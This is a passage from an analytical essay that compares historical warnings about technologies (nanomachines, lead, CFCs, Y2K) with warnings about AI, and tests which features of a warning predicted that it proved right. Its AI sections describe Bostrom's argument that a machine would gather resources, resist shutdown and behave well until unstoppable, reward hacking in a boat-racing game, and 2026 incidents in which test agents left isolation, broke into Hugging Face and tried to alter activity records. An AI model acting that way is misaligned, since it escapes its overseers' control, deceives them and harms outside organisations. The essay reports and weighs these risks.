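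Software can also copy itself much more easily than nanomachines could. A program needs no new chemistry, only a computer to run on, although the supply of computers limits how many copies can run, just as the chemicals in the bottle would have limited Drexler's replicators. In some accounts of an AI catastrophe, the AI invents nanomachines and uses them as a weapon. All the doubts about nanomachines apply to those accounts, but other accounts do not depend on nanomachines.

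Drexler has since made a similar argument about AI. In a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argued that people could get the benefits of very capable AI from many separate services, without building a single independent agent that pursues its own goals. The parallel with the desktop factory is close, but the incentives differ. In 2004 he could say that there was little incentive to build a free-living replicator, whereas companies already compete to sell AI agents that act on their own.

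| Entry | Self-replicating nanomachines |
|---|---|
| Who warned | Drexler in 1986, with training in engineering and a loose affiliation to MIT, against the view of most chemists who later addressed the question. Joy in 2000, an insider in computing with no training in chemistry |
| Who opposed | Smalley and many other scientists, who thought the machines impossible. Kurzweil accepted the danger but opposed relinquishment |
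| Who stood to gain or lose | Drexler was promoting the same technology. Smalley and other researchers had public funding at stake. Joy had little to gain |
| Mechanism claimed | Machines that build with single molecules copy themselves, escape and turn living matter into more machines |
| Evidence at the time | Calculations from known physics, and the example of bacteria. No working part of an assembler |
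| Prediction | Drexler: possible destruction of the biosphere within days of a release, with no probability. Joy: assemblers "quite likely" by about 2020 |
| Response | Voluntary guidelines, a British inquiry in 2003–04 and Drexler's revised design. No government ban |
| Outcome | Unresolved, because nobody has built the machines. Joy's date was wrong, and Drexler no longer thinks that useful factories need free-living replicators |

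## Who warned about AI, and on what evidence

The warning about AI began with a founder of the field, the mathematician Alan Turing, whose ideas underlie the modern computer. In a talk in Manchester in 1951, he said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He said they would not die, they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and people should expect them to take control at some stage. Outsiders then took up the warning, and by 2026 the people building the machines were giving it.

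### Three founders

In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), warned in *Science* that a machine may pursue a goal other than the one people meant to give it, and may act too fast for them to step in. His best evidence was a draughts program by Arthur Samuel of IBM, which had learned to beat its author. Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in.

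In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo anyone at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000. He was mostly hopeful and wrote that human survival depended on building it early. By 1998, according to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, he suspected that the word "survival" should be replaced with "extinction".

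All three men were insiders, but they devoted only a few pages of their long careers to these remarks. Their evidence was a single program that played draughts, and the machine Good predicted had not been built by the date he gave.

### Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Eliezer Yudkowsky was 20, with no degree or academic post, when he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. The institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at first aimed to build superintelligent AI as soon as possible. Within a few years he concluded that such a machine would probably be fatal unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals. He published mainly online, and few AI researchers read his work.

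Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who had helped find the flaw in the Brookhaven safety argument, gave the case a more careful form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He had also studied physics and neuroscience but did not build AI systems. In simplified form, his argument has four steps:

1. Somebody builds a machine that is better than people at designing machines, and Good's explosion follows.
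2. Intelligence does not bring good aims with it, so the machine could have almost any goal.
3. Nearly every goal is easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach if people switch the machine off. The machine would therefore tend to gather resources and resist being switched off.
4. A machine that understood this would have a reason to behave well until nobody could stop it.

Nobody in 2014 had a system on which to test these steps. The fourth step also limits what a test can show, because a dangerous machine that was waiting to act would behave like a safe one. Critics could fairly say this makes the claim hard to refute, but researchers could still look for the predicted behaviour in weaker systems, which would be worse at hiding it.

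Most AI researchers ignored the argument, and those who considered it tended to reject it. In 2009 Eric Horvitz, then president of the field's main American association, convened a panel of researchers at Asilomar, modelled on the biologists' 1975 meeting there. The panel was sceptical of both an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. In 2026 Horvitz, now Microsoft's chief scientific officer, co-wrote a paper arguing that an intelligence explosion might begin soon.

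### Russell, Hinton and Bengio

Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was the first leading AI researcher of his generation to campaign about the risks of AI. In 2014 he published a newspaper article about them with Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, the physicist who had answered Walter Wagner's letter about black holes. Developing Wiener's point, Russell argued that engineers build machines to pursue a fixed objective, that nobody can write down everything people care about, and that a capable machine with an incomplete objective will resist correction. He proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to let people correct them.

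By then there was some evidence that an AI's objective could go wrong. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a program on a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over, and never finished the race. This did not show that a program would resist correction. Many researchers remained unimpressed. Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

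Two events in the spring of 2023 weakened the idea that only people who did not understand AI worried about it. In March the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning charity, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. According to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*, the more than 1,100 signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio. Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for the methods behind modern AI. In May Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

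Hinton had previously thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away. He changed his mind partly because many copies of a model can each learn something different and immediately share it with the others, which people cannot do. He had seen evidence that the systems were improving fast, but not that they would turn against people.

Later that May, Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no mechanism, date or probability, so events in any particular year cannot refute it. Its value was in showing that people with the relevant training took the risk seriously. Opinion in the field was divided. In a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers that autumn, the median respondent put the chance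 of extinction or something similarly bad at about 5 per cent. Most of the people invited to take the survey did not reply.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, complained in a letter quoted by The Hill that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns". Outsiders also continued to warn about AI. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argued that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth will die". Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project, found their arguments plausible on the surface but often speculative, and noted that they relied heavily on parables.

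### The builders speak

In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and two of its other founders. The letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a pause.

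On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. In an interview described in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he said that he had spent only four months at Anthropic and had not seen it compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he worried about what the pressure to win would do later. His charge of irresponsibility is therefore mainly a prediction about the effects of incentives. His statement that colleagues believe AI could kill everyone is first-hand evidence, but only of what they believe.

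The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), backed him up. Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but did not show how he reached the number. He added in the same post, quoted by CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his own estimate, not Anthropic's, and that he considers the risk from current models low.

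### The September paper

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gave a much fuller argument. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Horvitz, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The company authors signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (InfoCom, 2026).

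They describe the same mechanism as Good, but support it with data. AI systems do more and more of the research that produces better AI systems, which then do still more of it. Anthropic reported that the share of its research work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The authors estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, a single company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

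Research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Whether progress speeds up after full automation depends on a number the authors call *r*, the returns to research effort. Roughly, it is how many times the AI workforce doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. The next doubling of that total needs twice as much work, so:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2 ÷ 2^r

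If *r* is 1.5, the workforce has grown to 2.8 times its previous size, and the next doubling takes 71 per cent as long as the last. If *r* is 0.7, the next doubling takes 23 per cent longer, and progress slows. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold in about 18 months, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

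The condition is demanding. Experiments use a lot of computing power, and the limited data suggest that no explosion of this kind can happen if experiments must grow along with the models. Nobody knows whether they must. Training runs can take three months or more, and the paper has no direct evidence on how much such delays would slow progress. The paper also says that automation has not yet reached the point at which an explosion would start.

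Most of this evidence is about how fast AI is progressing. Faster progress would leave less time to solve the alignment problem, but it does not show that the problem is hard. The evidence given for the claim that people could lose control is a recent incident.

### When agents went out of bounds

In July 2026 OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests on about 1,200 agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but Chan and colleagues write that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without authorisation. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and tried to tamper with records of their activity. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its August report that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test would be scored.

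Soon afterwards Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. According to Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*, the company had switched off the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards for testing, and misconfigured test environments had let the models reach the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute separately reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests.

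This is better evidence than anyone had in 2014. The boat in the lagoon exploited a game, whereas these agents broke into other organisations' computers. The attempt to alter records also bears directly on whether people can supervise them. But nobody has shown that the agents sought more power than the task seemed to require, or that they could have kept running if their operators had tried to shut them down.

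The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell goes further, arguing that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards, left a route to the internet by mistake, and could have stopped the model at any time had anyone been paying attention (Ball, 2026, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*). She is right that these were failures of ordinary security. But her condition about paying attention matters, because the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July. People who fear a loss of control expect it to happen when nobody is watching closely enough.

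### Since October

On 5 November METR published the first detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up AI research at a leading company, after four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main result, that by October Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, because they answered with little thought and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

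Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's researchers disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). OpenAI released richer data on its own research that month and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure.

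The two results do not settle the matter, but the warnings still became more urgent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself. He sees "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or somebody will overthrow the government. Most of his colleagues in AI safety expect such risks to be a few years off. Christiano named a date, May 2027, by which readers can see whether anything of the kind has occurred. If it has not, that would not prove him wrong, because he claimed only "a reasonable chance."

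### Are the warnings advertising?

The makers of leaded petrol and CFCs denied that their products were dangerous, while the heads of AI companies have said that theirs might be. Sceptics answer that such warnings make the products seem more powerful. Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, thinks talk of existential threats may, deliberately or not, hide present harms such as fraud and deepfakes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that investors put in billions more each time somebody says AI will kill everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned.

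This is a weak account of individual motives, and neither Marcus nor Ball relies on it. Both think Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He has since pledged to donate his equity, according to *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter. Hinton gave up his post at Google. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company even though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them.

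Marcus has a stronger case about effects, because an employee's honest fear can still help a company sell its product. That would be a reason to discount what companies say about their own importance, but it doesn't affect whether the fear is justified.

Ball's main complaint is about expertise. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause human extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face incident, which anyone could have read about in the newspapers. Prospect similarly argues that building a technology does not make someone an expert on the society it enters, and quotes the linguist Emily Bender on how readily journalists defer to the industry.

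Ball is largely right about extinction, since no job at an AI company gives anyone experience of it, but he is less right about the speed of progress. Anthropic holds METR's redacted evidence, and its employees know things about the pace of research that outsiders cannot look up. Insiders' views therefore deserve more weight on how fast AI is improving than on what it would do to the world.

Defenders of the warning also point out that many academics with no company to promote agree with it. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves helped write the September paper. This supports the warning, but the agreement is less independent than it looks. Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, and Anthropic's founders set it up because they were already worried. People who find Bostrom's argument convincing are more likely to take a job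 in AI safety, so we should expect many people in such jobs to believe it. Even METR, which takes no money from AI companies, acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at them. Hinton and Bengio's agreement is stronger evidence, because they spent decades building the technology without sharing the fear and changed their minds late.

### Experts who disagree

LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 prize, took no part in the September paper, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. He has argued for years that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so engineers can build capable machines without it. That answers the cruder warning that intelligent machines will want to dominate, but not Bostrom's, whose third step requires only a goal that is easier to reach if nobody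 interferes. LeCun also thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence because they learn too little about the physical world. If he is right, the danger is further off, but he expects other methods to reach that level and has founded a company to pursue one.

Marcus accepts more of the case for AI risk than his headline suggests. He presumes that machines will eventually be superintelligent, and thinks AI is already causing harm. But he doubts that machines are trying to take over or will be soon, and says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how a machine that wanted to kill everyone would do it. He adds that people who predict a war between humans and machines seem to know nothing about war. Humans are numerous, scattered and able to fight back, so this is a serious objection to the claim that everyone would die. It is a weaker objection to the claim that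 people could permanently lose control, which would not require killing everyone.

Former insiders disagree too. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* reports that Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety specialist now at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence. She is more worried that someone will use unreliable AI models to run nuclear plants. Her criticism applies to Hubinger's 10 per cent, but not to the estimates of *r*, which are quantified, though uncertain.

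| Entry | To 1970 | 2000–2014 | 2014–2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who warned | Turing, Wiener and Good, all insiders | Yudkowsky, with no degree or academic post. Bostrom, with a post in philosophy | Russell, Hinton and Bengio, then heads of AI companies | Staff and chief scientists of AI companies, with Hinton, Bengio and other academics |
| Who opposed | Samuel. Most others took no notice | Most AI researchers who considered it | LeCun, Ng and many others | LeCun, Marcus, Mitchell, Khlaaf and others |
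| Who stood to gain or lose | Nobody much | Small institutes that lived on donations | Hinton gave up his post. Companies had sales at stake | Companies were preparing to sell shares. Some warners gave up equity |
| Mechanism claimed | Machines take goals literally, outthink people and design their successors | An intelligence explosion, then a machine that gathers resources and resists being switched off | The same, with incomplete objectives and copies that pool what they learn | AI automates AI research, and progress outruns human oversight |
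| Evidence at the time | A draughts program | Theory only | Fast gains in ability, and programs that exploited badly chosen rewards | AI doing a growing share of research, and agents breaking into real systems. No attempt to seize lasting control |
| Prediction | Good: an ultraintelligent machine, probably before 2000 | Disaster by default if anyone builds superintelligence, with no date | A risk of extinction, with no date or number in the 2023 statement | Hubinger: over 10 per cent within a decade. Christiano: "a reasonable chance" of disaster within six months |
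| Response | None | A little private funding | Research funding, and government safety institutes from 2023 | Some paused tests, outside evaluators in companies, and state laws |
| Outcome | Unresolved. Good's date was wrong | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |

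## Which features of a warning predicted that it would prove right

Nobody can yet check warnings about AI against the outcome, so people have to judge them by what is visible now, such as who is warning and what evidence they have. If past warnings that proved right differed in such features, at the time they were made, from those that proved wrong, the differences might help people judge new warnings.

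### Mazur's 31 alarms

Allan Mazur made the most careful attempt to find such a difference. He started from a collection by Edward Lawless, whose team identified more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology alarmed part of the public. Lawless chose 45 for detailed study. He wanted them to be representative but followed no strict rules, and he left out transport accidents, industrial fires, workplace hazards and nearly everything to do with national security. Mazur took 31 warnings about health from these 45. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004) mentions thalidomide, asbestos, X-rays, the contraceptive pill and the flavouring monosodium glutamate (MSG) among Mazur's cases.

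Mazur recorded each alarm's early features, including who raised it, what biases its main sponsors had and how the press covered it. He then compared these features with his verdicts on the alarms, 18 of which he had judged valid and 13 not.

The source made the clearest difference. Alarms that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were valid more than twice as often as alarms from government officials or citizen advocates. Valid warnings also tended to come when the news was not already full of other threats. The amount of coverage made no difference. *Resources* quotes Mazur's finding that "hyped" warnings, for which sources or journalists had made unusual efforts to get attention, were as likely to be valid as the rest.

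*Silent Spring* had both features associated with false alarms. Mazur classed Carson as a citizen, and her book appeared soon after the scares over thalidomide and over cranberries treated with a weedkiller. Most of her claims still held up, so these features make a false alarm more likely but don't guarantee one.

The odds are uncertain because there are only 31 cases. Eighteen out of 31 is 58 per cent, but if the 31 were a random sample of a much larger set of similar alarms, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 41 to 74 per cent. Halving the width of that range would take about four times as many cases.

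Comparisons within the 31 alarms are even less reliable. Suppose, using invented counts, that 15 alarms came from scientific reports and 12 of those were valid, while 16 came from elsewhere and 6 of those were valid. The rates would be 80 and 38 per cent, a ratio of just over two. If the source made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in the same direction about once in 50 samples. But Mazur looked at several features, and with five features the probability that at least one would show such a gap by chance is nearer one in ten. His negative result about hype is also weak evidence, since a study this small would usually miss a moderate difference.

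The verdicts also depend on who is judging. Mazur considered the cranberry scare a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner classed it as unresolved. They also took two alleged false alarms from Mazur's book, mercury in fish and MSG, and rated both real risks. If those two were among his 13 false alarms, counting them as valid would raise the share of valid warnings from 58 to 65 per cent.

### Four false alarms out of 88

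Mazur found that 42 per cent of his alarms were false. Hansen and Tickner studied 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms, and accepted fewer than 5 per cent of them as false. One would expect such a list to contain more false alarms than Mazur's, so the low figure must come largely from their criteria.

Their full list shows where the other 84 went:

| Category | Number of cases | Example |
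|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites, which can form carcinogens but keep meat free of botulism |
| Accepted as a false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

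Hansen and Tickner counted only alarms that regulators had acted on. This rule removed 11 cases, but not all of them were false alarms in the ordinary sense. The Dalkon Shield, for example, was a contraceptive device that injured many women.

Requiring high confidence that there was no harm had a larger effect, because it is very hard to show that something is harmless. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had at that time classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. A doubtful case could therefore easily fail to count as a false alarm. To count as a real risk, a case needed only a hazard and some exposure to it, so even a small hazard could easily qualify.

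Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected to this second standard because the researchers had labelled risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, he said they had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or an ambiguous statistical association as a proven cause. He argued that such criteria could classify even a non-existent risk as real, which might explain why the researchers found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that others might sort some of the cases differently, but they are confident that the number of genuine false alarms is small.

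Even with perfect criteria, 4 in 88 would not be the base rate of false alarms, because of how the researchers built the list. They searched for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed experts, and a few books, including one by Carson's critic Steven Milloy, supplied most of the cases. The list leaves out lead in petrol, presumably because none of these authors called it a scare. It also leaves out baseless warnings that nobody complained about.

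The earlier journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), concluded that worry about false positives is not a reasonable argument against using the precautionary principle in future. This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Hansen and Tickner suggest that agencies make few needless rules because lawsuits, cost-benefit tests and slow procedures stop them from acting on weak evidence. If so, the low number of false positives reflects how much evidence the agencies required, and it might rise if they began acting on weaker warnings.

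### The Cassandra coefficient

Clarke and Eddy, two former White House security officials, approached the problem from the other end. In their book *Warnings* (2017), they looked for people who had predicted a disaster correctly and been ignored, like Cassandra, the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. From these cases they drew up a "Cassandra coefficient" to help officials spot the next one. It has four parts, each with its own list of signs:

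- The warning: for example, whether it seems outlandish, whether nothing like it has happened before, and whether anyone could do something about it.
- The decision-makers: whether they leave the problem to others, stick to their existing agenda or settle for a half-measure.
- The possible Cassandra: whether the person is a proven technical expert who reasons from data, feels personally responsible and perhaps has an off-putting manner.
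- The critics: whether they have money or reputation invested in the accepted view, or reject the warner for not being an expert.

They put Eliezer Yudkowsky forward as a possible Cassandra but leave open whether he is right. In an article for the news site GeekWire, they call him "a divisive figure" and compare the fears about superintelligence with engineers' warnings before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. They describe a wait-and-see approach to AI as "a form of satisficing", or settling for what seems good enough, which is one of the signs on their list. Yudkowsky easily fits most of the signs, but he had not built AI systems, so in that sense he was not a proven technical expert.

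Bayesian Investor's *Book review* is sceptical of the whole method. The reviewer, a professional investor, says that thousands of competent people warn about particular companies, and that the warnings that come true look too much like the ones that don't. One of the book's successes is an analyst who foresaw the near-collapse of the bank Citigroup in 2008, but picking him out is easy in hindsight. The reviewer applied the coefficient to the early warnings about Bernard Madoff, who ran a huge investment fraud, and found that it would have given them fairly low priority. He also started to apply it to several other warnings, including one about the dangers of "dihydrogen monoxide", a name for water used in a hoax, and got "maybe" each time.

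The book mentions some failed warnings, including the population bomb and Y2K, but the reviewer doubts that its advice would help anyone avoid similar mistakes. He also found an error that matters for the AI chapter. Clarke and Eddy wrote that nearly every expert expected an intelligence explosion within 70 years, but he says fewer than half did.

Clair Patterson and Walter Wagner both warned of something that most experts denied, and both had opponents with money and careers at stake. The collider disaster Wagner warned of was more outlandish and had no precedent, which on this approach helps to explain why people might wrongly dismiss it. Nearly all the signs that set the two men apart concern expertise and data. Most of the other signs help to explain why people ignore a warning, but people ignore false warnings for the same reasons.

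Clarke and Eddy were trying to identify warnings that deserve a second look, and such a search can be useful even if many of its picks are mistaken. The reviewer thinks the small government office they propose for checking unusual warnings would be cheap enough to try.

### The nine cases side by side

The nine cases above include warnings that proved wrong as well as warnings that proved right, so they allow a rough test of individual features. They contain ten warnings, because different people warned of Y2K system failures and of social collapse. The table counts a warning as right if it was vindicated. It also counts the warning of Y2K system failures as right, because the fault proved real and the failures were then averted. Carson was right about wildlife and pesticide resistance, but her warning about cancer remains unresolved. The recombinant DNA warning was wrong about most experiments,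 but not all.

In the column headings, "Cause measured" means that somebody had measured the supposed cause in the world, such as the amount of CFCs in the air, even if nobody had yet seen the harm. "Searching rebuttal" means that the warning's opponents had evidence that would probably have revealed the danger if it had been real.

| Warning | Trained in the field | Post | Against most experts | Cause measured | Gave a number or date | Opponents had much to lose | Searching rebuttal | Outcome |
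|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in petrol (Patterson) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Right |
| CFCs (Molina and Rowland) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Right |
| Global warming (1965 and 1979 panels) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Right |
| DDT (Carson) | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | Mostly right |
| Y2K failures (de Jager) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Right |
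| Famine (Ehrlich) | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Wrong |
| Recombinant DNA (Berg) | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Mostly wrong |
| Y2K collapse (North) | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Wrong |
| Colliders (Wagner) | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Wrong |
| Nanomachines (Drexler) | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Unresolved |

Excluding nanomachines, five of the nine remaining warnings were right. For each feature, the next table shows how many of these warnings with that feature were right.

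| Feature | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in the field | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Post | 3 of 5 | – | 2 of 4 |
| Against most experts | 2 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 4 |
| Cause measured | 5 of 6 | – | 0 of 3 |
| Stated a mechanism | 5 of 9 | – | – |
| Gave a number or date | 4 of 6 | – | 1 of 3 |
| Opponents had much to lose | 4 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Searching rebuttal | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 5 of 5 |

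A stated mechanism did not predict which warnings would prove right, because every warning had one. Wagner could explain how a black hole might consume the Earth about as clearly as Rowland could explain how chlorine destroys ozone, but more of the steps in Rowland's explanation had been checked.

Warnings based on measurements did much better. When Patterson, Molina and Rowland, and the 1965 presidential panel issued their warnings, nobody had clearly observed the harm they feared, but somebody had measured the lead, CFCs or carbon dioxide building up. Ehrlich is the exception. His figures on population growth were sound, but he was wrong about harvests and birth rates. Measuring the cause is therefore not enough when the harm also depends on how people respond.

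Hansen and Tickner's four false alarms include two more exceptions. In January 1976 a new strain of flu, similar to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, infected twelve soldiers in New Jersey and killed one of them. A major epidemic had followed every previous new strain, and a panel of leading experts voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole American population. The experts had training and posts, had the virus itself to study, and expected the epidemic in the next flu season, but it never came. They had not established how easily the virus spread between people. A British team gave it to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. The second exception is saccharin. Researchers had measured bladder cancer in rats, but the sweetener turned out to cause it in a way that does not seem to apply to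 people.

Four of the six warnings that gave a number or a date proved right, compared with one of the three that gave neither, but with so few cases the difference could easily be luck. A number or a date is mainly useful because it lets people eventually judge whether a warning was right. The famines Ehrlich predicted did not happen by his deadline, whereas Drexler set no deadline for his replicators, so his warning is still unresolved.

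Warnings that had wealthy opponents proved true in four cases out of five. This is probably because an industry has a lot to lose only once its product is in wide use, when scientists can measure its effects. An opponent's interest is a reason to check the rebuttal, but it does not make the warning true. For example, the laboratories that defended their colliders had expensive machines at stake and were right.

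The quality of the rebuttal perfectly separated the right warnings from the wrong ones, but it is also the feature most open to hindsight, since a rebuttal looks better once it has proved right. Ångström's mistaken rebuttal, based on a tube of carbon dioxide, convinced most physicists for decades. It is fairer to ask whether the opponents' test could have shown that they were wrong. Kehoe's records of monitored workers could not have shown a mild impairment in children, and managers who ignored the Y2K fault had no test. In contrast, the studies of weakened gut bacteria could have found that they spread, the tests of embedded chips in 1999 could have found many failures, and astronomers could have found no old white dwarfs. Someone with enough technical knowledge can ask this question before the outcome is known, but the answer will sometimes be wrong, as Ångström's contemporaries would probably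 have said that his test was a good one.

These counts are too small to prove anything. A feature assigned at random to five of the nine settled warnings would match exactly the five that proved right once in 126 tries, but with eight features, the chance that at least one would match this well is about 6 per cent. The coding was also not blind, since whoever fills in such a table already knows how each warning turned out, and words like "partly" leave room to adjust the entries to fit.

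### Three kinds of outsider

Whether outsiders were right more or less often depends on which kind of outsider one counts:

- By training: people with only partial training, or none, were right in two cases out of six. Those fully trained in the field were right in all three.
- By post: people without a post were right in two cases out of four, and those with one in three out of five, which is hardly a difference.
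- By opinion: people who went against most experts were right in two cases out of four, and so were those who agreed with them. Carson is hard to place because the experts were divided.

If an outsider is anyone who lacks at least one of the three, everyone in the table except the climate panels was an outsider. Four of their eight settled warnings were right, which is no better than chance. Carson, Wagner and North lacked all three at least in part, and of them only Carson was right.

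Replacing a single case can change the result. Callendar predicted global warming without training in meteorology, a post or the support of most experts, but he is not in the table because he expected the warming to do good. If he replaced the panels, people without a post would have been right in three cases out of five and people with a post in only two out of four, so the outsiders would have the better record.

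Holding a post mattered little in the table, partly because people with posts often speak outside their own research. Mazur's successful category was narrower and covered only warnings that came as reports of ordinary scientific work. Patterson and Rowland were reporting their own results, the climate panels were reviewing specialists' measurements and models, and all three warnings were right. Ehrlich was a Stanford professor, but he was writing a popular book about subjects he had not studied, and Berg's group was asking for experiments that nobody had done. Of the six settled warnings that did not come from ordinary research, only Carson's and de Jager's were right. This agrees with Mazur, but so few cases provide only weak support.

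### The warnings nobody remembers

Five of the nine warnings proved right, but that proportion can't be used to estimate how often warnings in general prove right, because the cases are not a random sample. The list deliberately includes well-known examples of both correct and mistaken warnings.

The same few cases also appear in many lists. *Averting Catastrophe*, a book reviewed in The Scientist, examines how the United States has dealt with risky technologies. Three of its five case studies, on recombinant DNA, the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect, are also in the table above. The book's research was expected to show that the country had botched the job, but it found "a surprisingly intelligent process". The European Environment Agency, by contrast, uses the ozone case as an example of acting too late.

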